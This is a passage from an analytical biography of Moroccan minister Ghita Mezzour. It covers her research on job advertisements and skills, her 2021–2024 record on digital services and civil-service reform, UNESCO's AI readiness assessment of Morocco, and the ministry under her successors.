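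The researchers first surveyed 79 people in three large cities, drawn from companies, public bodies, universities, recruitment agencies, funders and young people, and mapped the contacts between these groups. Universities received very little information from companies about the jobs available, and young people heard little from either. The team also analysed official reports and tweets, and found that universities wrote about teaching and research but little about employment, while companies wrote about their products but little about education. A survey of 79 people can't give precise figures for a country, but its results and those of the text analysis support each other.

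To supply the missing information, the team collected job advertisements every week from more than ten Moroccan recruitment sites. The same job often appears on several sites in different formats, so they wrote programs to remove duplicates and to extract the job title, place, languages, education and skills from each text. Soft skills, such as teamwork, are especially hard to extract because employers describe them in so many ways. The team's method reached an F-score of 0.84, compared with 0.54 for earlier work. The F-score combines two measures:

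F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the extracted skills that are correct, and R is the share of the skills in the advertisements that the program finds. A program would score 0.84 if it found 90% of the skills and 79% of those it extracted were correct. This is a clear improvement if both methods were tested on similar advertisements.

The researchers concentrated on cars, cybersecurity and offshoring, the work that foreign companies send to Morocco. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, summarised the offshoring results in a May 2019 fact sheet, *Educating Moroccan Youth for a Productive Future*. Call centres and similar employers asked for no more than two years of higher education but also for fluent French, which Moroccans usually need more education to acquire. This finding is useful because it points to a contradiction in employers' requirements that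 a university can't fix by changing its courses.

IT companies wanted candidates with about five years of higher education who knew JavaScript, Java and PHP. According to PRB, universities were teaching the most common international programming languages, which most local employers didn't use. This is odd, because Java and JavaScript are among the most common languages in the world. The advice to teach what local employers use is still sensible, but a degree lasts longer than many programming trends, and graduates may want to work abroad.

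The main advantage of job advertisements over surveys is that they are cheap to collect and quickly show changes in demand. But they miss work that people find through relatives or in the informal economy, and employers may accept less than they advertise for. The project's final summary describes what employers want in much more detail than what students learn, and it gives no overall measure of the mismatch the project set out to study. After the grant ended, Mezzour co-wrote a 2021 paper that compared the cybersecurity skills employers want with those students learn.

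A more serious difficulty is that Morocco may have too few jobs. PRB reports that the country added roughly two jobs in 2018 for every five people who joined the workforce. Better courses could fill vacancies that now stay empty and might attract some employers, but they can't close a gap that large. PRB also reports that people with higher education were five times more likely to be unemployed than those without any degree. This fits Mezzour's idea that degrees teach the wrong skills, but it could also mean that there are too few graduate jobs, or that graduates can afford to wait for a good one.

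According to the National Academies page, the project raised awareness through meetings, talks and conversations with decision-makers, but the page does not mention any university that changed a course as a result. PRB's fact sheet is not independent confirmation, because USAID also paid for it and PRB took its findings from the team's papers. Some of Mezzour's colleagues continued to study the subject. Khaouja, Kassou and Ghogho reviewed methods for the same task without her in *A Survey on Skill Identification from Online Job Ads* (2021).

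### DASEC

Mezzour founded DASEC while both projects were running. Profiles describe it as a data-analysis company, though most of them probably rely on her own biography. No customer list, published contract or independent review of its products has turned up, so it is unclear what exactly DASEC sold, who bought it or whether it made money. No evidence connects its business with the research on attacks or job advertisements.

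Her role in the company is a little clearer, although Kasraoui is the only source for the year she stopped managing it, 2021. She may have kept her shares after that, but no available record shows whether she did.

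## Minister from 2021 to 2024: what she did and what she said about AI

King Mohammed VI appointed Mezzour to Aziz Akhannouch's government on 7 October 2021. She was in her mid-thirties and, according to Morocco World News, one of seven women in the new cabinet. Her portfolio combined the digital transition, including moving public services online, with reform of the civil service and its procedures. She told EPFL Alumni in March 2023 that the government had combined them because it believed digital technology could help drive administrative reform. This makes sense, since an online form saves little time if the applicant must still take the same papers to the same offices. But many of those offices belong to other ministries, and a minister delegate would need their cooperation to simplify procedures.

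In the interview where she said politics hadn't necessarily been a goal, she attributed her appointment to the government's wish for more diversity in age and gender. She did not mention a party, but she had a link to PAM, one of the parties in Akhannouch's coalition. Al-Rahali's *Minister Ghitha Mezour Reviews Her Ministry's Achievements*, published on PAM's website, reports a speech she gave at the party's regional conference for Rabat-Salé-Kénitra. She praised PAM's openness and the chances it gave young people and women to enter politics, then went through her ministry's record. The article dates the speech to Saturday 18 September, which must be wrong, because from 2021 to 2024 that date fell on a Saturday only in 2021, before she took office.

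PAM evidently regarded her as a member, since it also published a flattering profile of her after her appointment. It is unclear when she joined the party or whether she had any tie to it before 2021.

### Civil servants and online services

Much of what she told the party conference was about government employees. After the government reached an agreement with the unions, one law gave fathers in the civil service paternity leave, and another created a joint welfare institution for staff whose ministries had none. EPFL Alumni reported that the leave was 15 days and also mentioned a higher minimum wage for government workers. Mezzour called the leave a major step forward for women because it would help parents share responsibility for a new child.

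These are the easiest of her results to verify, because it is clear whether a law has passed. Other people also deserve a good deal of the credit, since the unions negotiated the agreement with the government as a whole.

On digital services, she mostly cited totals. MAP reported her saying in a lecture in Lausanne that citizens could use more than 300 public services online and businesses another 200. EPFL's *Unlocking Morocco’s Digital Potential* (2023) dates the lecture to 6 October 2023. Some of these services must have existed before her term, so a 2021 figure would make the totals more informative. The totals also don't show how many people used the services, or how many still had to visit an office to finish the procedure.

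Access was a further limit. She told EPFL Alumni that 93% of the population had internet coverage, a high rate for Africa, but acknowledged that smartphones were often too expensive for household incomes. Her ministry was considering ways to help people buy them, though she announced no scheme in the interview. In January 2022, according to Kasraoui, she had argued that digital administration should begin with affordable internet access for all Moroccans.

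### Why a ranking is poor evidence about a minister

MAP's report of the Lausanne lecture refers oddly to "five Moroccan centers" in the latest e-governance index. The Arabic word *marākiz* can mean either "centres" or "places" in a ranking, so Mezzour most likely said that Morocco had climbed five places.

The index was probably the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which comes out every two years and averages three scores between 0 and 1:

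index = (online services + telecommunications + human capital) / 3

Human capital here mainly means literacy and schooling. A digital minister has most influence over the first score, some over the second and hardly any over the third. If her ministry's work raised the online services score by 0.09, the index would rise by only 0.03, and a small fall in the human capital score could cancel that gain.

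Much of a new minister's first ranking also reflects her predecessors' work. The latest edition when she spoke dated from September 2022, less than a year after she took office, and figures on schooling usually lag by a year or more. A country's place also depends on other countries' results, so Morocco could rise five places without improving if the five countries just above it got worse.

### MoroccoTech and the plans to train more people

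Mezzour's ministry launched MoroccoTech in early 2022. She wanted it to publicise Morocco's many scattered digital projects, especially to foreign investors, and to unite researchers and companies around the digital transition. As she described it, MoroccoTech was mainly a national brand. In support of it she claimed, among other things, that Morocco was one of Africa's top three countries for IT outsourcing and that its team had placed third in the International Olympiad in Informatics. The Olympiad officially ranks individual contestants, not teams, so it is unclear what the second claim refers to.

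She cited positive feedback from investors but gave no numerical target for MoroccoTech, and no estimate of the investment it brought in has been found. Even a rise in investment would be hard to attribute to a brand, because companies choose a country for its wages, languages, taxes and engineers.

She set a clearer target for training, telling EPFL Alumni that Morocco produced around 15,000 to 20,000 digital graduates a year and that she wanted four or five times as many. That would be between 60,000 and 100,000 a year, a very wide range for a target, and she gave no deadline. Universities would also need several years to recruit teachers and graduate the first students, so graduate numbers in 2024 would be weak evidence of whether the plan was working.

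JobInTech was meant to be quicker, with free courses of three to six months. The organisations that run the courses also recruit the students. *Morocco Expands JobInTech Program to Equip 15,000 Youths with Digital Skills* (Quenum, 2024) reports that the authorities launched a pilot in 2023 at GITEX Africa, a technology fair in Marrakech. At the next fair, on 29 May 2024, the ministry signed an agreement with the state investment fund CDG and Maroc Numeric Cluster, a foundation that supports digital companies, to extend the programme nationwide. The target was to train 15,000 people by 2026, including 1,000 who, according to MAP, had already been trained in the pilot.

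The pilot had trained its 1,000 people in about a year. To reach 15,000 by the end of 2026, the partners had to train another 14,000 in about two and a half years, or roughly 5,400 a year, more than five times the pilot's pace. Mezzour had announced the same target and deadline in Lausanne in October 2023, almost eight months before the signing.

The programme continued after Mezzour left office. Wolfenden (2025) reports in *Morocco Launches New Phase of JobInTech Program in Dakhla* that it reached the southern city in November 2025. Her successor, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, chaired the launch and, according to Morocco World News, said its purpose was to train new experts in AI, cybersecurity, programming and data analysis. But with only weeks left before the deadline, no total has been found for the people trained since the pilot. It is also unclear how many found work in the field, which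 matters more than how many finished a course. Finding work may be difficult for some of them, since research Mezzour led in Rabat found that Moroccan IT companies wanted candidates with about five years of higher education. A six-month course could help a physics graduate meet that requirement, but would hardly do so for someone who had just left school.

### Digital Morocco 2030

Kasraoui lists three earlier national digital strategies, for 2005–2010, 2009–2013 and 2015–2020. The last had expired before Mezzour took office. In March 2023 she said that her ministry was finalising the next one, and that planning beyond 2030 made little sense because the technology changes so fast. The government presented Digital Morocco 2030 in September 2024, about a month before she left, so Morocco had no current published digital strategy for nearly all of her term.

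Yabiladi's *Morocco launches first national conference on ethical AI strategy* (2025) reports that the government allocated up to 11 billion dirhams and aimed to train 100,000 young people in digital skills and create 240,000 jobs by 2030. If the whole sum went on jobs, it would provide about 46,000 dirhams per job, which would not pay a salary for long. The plan therefore depends on private employers, and it is too early to judge the result.

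Mezzour also shares credit for the strategy with her successor, El Fallah Seghrouchni, who had two years to carry it out after Mezzour's ministry prepared it. Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that El Fallah Seghrouchni included the strategy among the achievements of her time at the ministry when she left in October 2026.

### An outside review of open government

Her ministry also supervised Morocco's part in the Open Government Partnership, an international body whose member governments promise specific steps towards transparency and then submit to a review. The partnership's *Morocco Results Report 2021 2023* (2024) covered a plan with at least 22 commitments. The reviewers found that work on four of them was internal to the administration and hadn't directly opened the government to citizens. Another four were carried out but were too modest to bring significant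 change.

The reviewers did credit Morocco with involving civil society more throughout the process, and described a formal procedure for choosing steering committee members. Some of the commitments belonged to parliament, which joined the plan when the government revised it in August 2022, so Mezzour's ministry wasn't responsible for every weak result. But the ministry ran the process, so it bears some responsibility for planning commitments that were too small to change anything.

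The review appeared in September 2024, a month before she left office, and no reply from her is on record. She probably faced other criticism too, since Moroccan MPs regularly question ministers and the country has a court of auditors.

### UNESCO's assessment of Morocco's readiness for AI

The fullest account of AI policy during her term is UNESCO's *Rapport d’évaluation de l’état de préparation à l’intelligence artificielle*, published in 2024. UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021 with the support of 193 member states. Morocco announced on 23 March 2022 that it would apply the recommendation, and formed a national steering committee. A year later the country joined a pilot project to test how ready countries were to govern and use AI.

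UNESCO's assessment method combines statistics with answers to questions about a country's institutions. It covers five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. More than 300 people from about fifty institutions took part in the consultations in Morocco, and 23 ministries and agencies contributed. Morocco became the first country in Africa or the Arab world to complete the assessment.

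Mezzour's ministry helped organise the workshops and collect the information. UNESCO called the ministry's team the keystone of that work and thanked Mezzour by name for her commitment. Any host minister could expect that courtesy, and it doesn't show what she did personally.

The ministry's role also makes the assessment less independent than an audit, because a government that helps to collect the evidence can influence what the assessors see. They nevertheless reported several gaps:

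- Morocco had no official AI strategy.
- Its law on personal data needed updating.
- It had no rules for deciding who is liable when an AI system causes harm, or for compensating the victims.
- It had no specific rules for public bodies that buy AI systems.
- It had no policy on AI's environmental effects, or on using AI to preserve cultural heritage and indigenous languages.

The missing liability rules are probably the most serious gap for ordinary people. If a hospital's AI program missed a tumour, the patient would have to argue under older laws about whether the doctor, the hospital or the software company was at fault.

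UNESCO was more positive about education. Many of Morocco's institutes and engineering schools taught AI, and women made up 42.2% of science and engineering graduates in 2018, one of the highest shares in the world. UNESCO recommended retraining workers whose skills would become obsolete and encouraging research on software that can process local languages. It also proposed that the commission overseeing the digital strategy, which Morocco was still waiting for, take charge of AI too, so that the two policies would not develop separately.

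### What Mezzour said about AI

Her main recorded statement on AI as minister comes from her speech at the opening of a two-day national symposium on responsible AI, which her ministry held with UNESCO. *Morocco Pioneers Ethical AI Implementation with Dedicated System Ambitions*, from the Moroccan Embassy in the United States, says she spoke on a Monday but gives no date. The symposium probably took place in 2023 or early 2024, because another speaker referred to a document from December 2022, Morocco was already receiving support from the UNESCO pilot it joined in about March 2023, and UNESCO's report followed in 2024.

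Mezzour said that Morocco wanted to create a dedicated "system" for AI, presumably meaning a network of institutions and companies. She argued that it would encourage innovation and economic growth and bring new services, jobs and skills. She pointed to research centres in Oujda, Rabat, Fez and Benguerir, and said that her ministry was working to help start-ups and outsourcing companies benefit. She also called for a comprehensive ethical framework as the basis of an effective policy on AI ethics. The Moroccan Embassy in the United States does not report what she thought the framework should require or forbid, or whether she wanted it to be legally binding.

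The warnings at the symposium came from Mounir Bensalah, secretary-general of the National Human Rights Council. He spoke about bias, deception, privacy and discrimination, particularly against women, and wanted systematic monitoring of AI's effects. The council had published 76 recommendations on AI and human rights in December 2022. Bensalah also cited a 2021 statement by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, that AI could have negative and even catastrophic effects if its developers and users paid too little attention to human rights. The embassy's headline named Mezzour, so a careless reader could attribute that warning to her.

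In her other statements from these years, she treated AI largely as a skill and a tool. She told EPFL Alumni in March 2023 that employers were eager to hire engineers who knew AI, data processing and cybersecurity, and she described using AI in her own research on graduates' skills. AMLD Africa, a machine-learning conference, listed her as a speaker in 2022, but its page does not include her remarks.

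Searches in English, French and Arabic found no statements by her as minister on AI safety (keeping very capable systems under control), binding AI regulation or cooperation between African countries on AI. This is weak evidence that she had no views on them, since much of what a minister says in parliament or on the radio is hard to find. The closest she came to discussing African cooperation was in Lausanne, where, according to MAP, she presented Morocco as a potential leader of the continent's digital transformation.

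Her optimism about jobs was normal for a minister seeking investors, and it is consistent with her 2026 remark to Fassi Fihri that AI was not to blame for every layoff. But AI could also hurt outsourcing, one of the industries she wanted it to help, because a program that can answer customers in good French competes with call centres. She is not on record as addressing that risk while in office.

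### Her replacement and the ministry since 2024

The king received a restructured government on 23 October 2024, and El Fallah Seghrouchni took over Mezzour's post and title. *Morocco's AI Trailblazer* (Faouzi, 2024) gives no reason for the change, and no public explanation from Akhannouch or Mezzour has been found. In March 2023, Mezzour had expected to remain minister for "a few more years".

El Fallah Seghrouchni was more specialised in AI than Mezzour. She was a professor of AI at Sorbonne University in Paris and had headed Ai movement, a Moroccan research centre that works under UNESCO's auspices. She also sat on UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology. The government may have chosen her because it wanted to give AI more weight, but her appointment doesn't establish why Mezzour had to leave, especially as other posts changed hands at the same time.

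AI did become more prominent. The ministry held Morocco's first national AI conference on 1 and 2 July 2025. In a video message, Akhannouch promised a strong and ethical national strategy and spoke of misinformation, data protection and the challenge to the labour market. By the end of El Fallah Seghrouchni's term, there was also a national AI roadmap, which was meant to move Morocco from consuming the technology to producing it. The roadmap partly filled the first gap on UNESCO's list.

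The government changed after elections on 23 September 2026. *SM le Roi Mohammed VI préside la cérémonie de nomination* (Moutawakil, 2026) reports that PAM came first with 97 of the 395 seats in the lower house. Its leader, El Mansouri, became Head of Government. Mezzour did not return to office, although she had praised the winning party. *King Mohammed VI Chairs Appointment Ceremony of New Moroccan Cabinet* (Al Mouahidi, 2026) lists Ahmed Rahhou as Minister of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Transformation and Administrative Reform from 16 October. Rahhou is a full minister, and Guellaa, the minister delegate for administrative reform, works under him. Both were still in post in early December, when allAfrica reported their meeting with a World Bank delegation.

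Rahhou has kept Digital Morocco 2030 and put the AI roadmap alongside it. In parliament on 16 November, he promised to raise 2.5 billion dirhams for start-ups and to connect 2,000 poorly served rural areas, according to Le360's *IA, internet rural, administration… Les grands chantiers annoncés par Ahmed Rahhou*. The second promise suggests that the coverage problem Mezzour described in 2022 is not yet solved. He also plans AI assistants to guide companies through official procedures and help officials draft laws. The ministry intends to test such tools on a small scale and measure their effect on productivity, quality and waiting times before using them more widely, which would give the public better evidence than a count of online services. Guellaa said a week later that the government would also continue training AI technicians, work that allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026) traces to the previous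 government.
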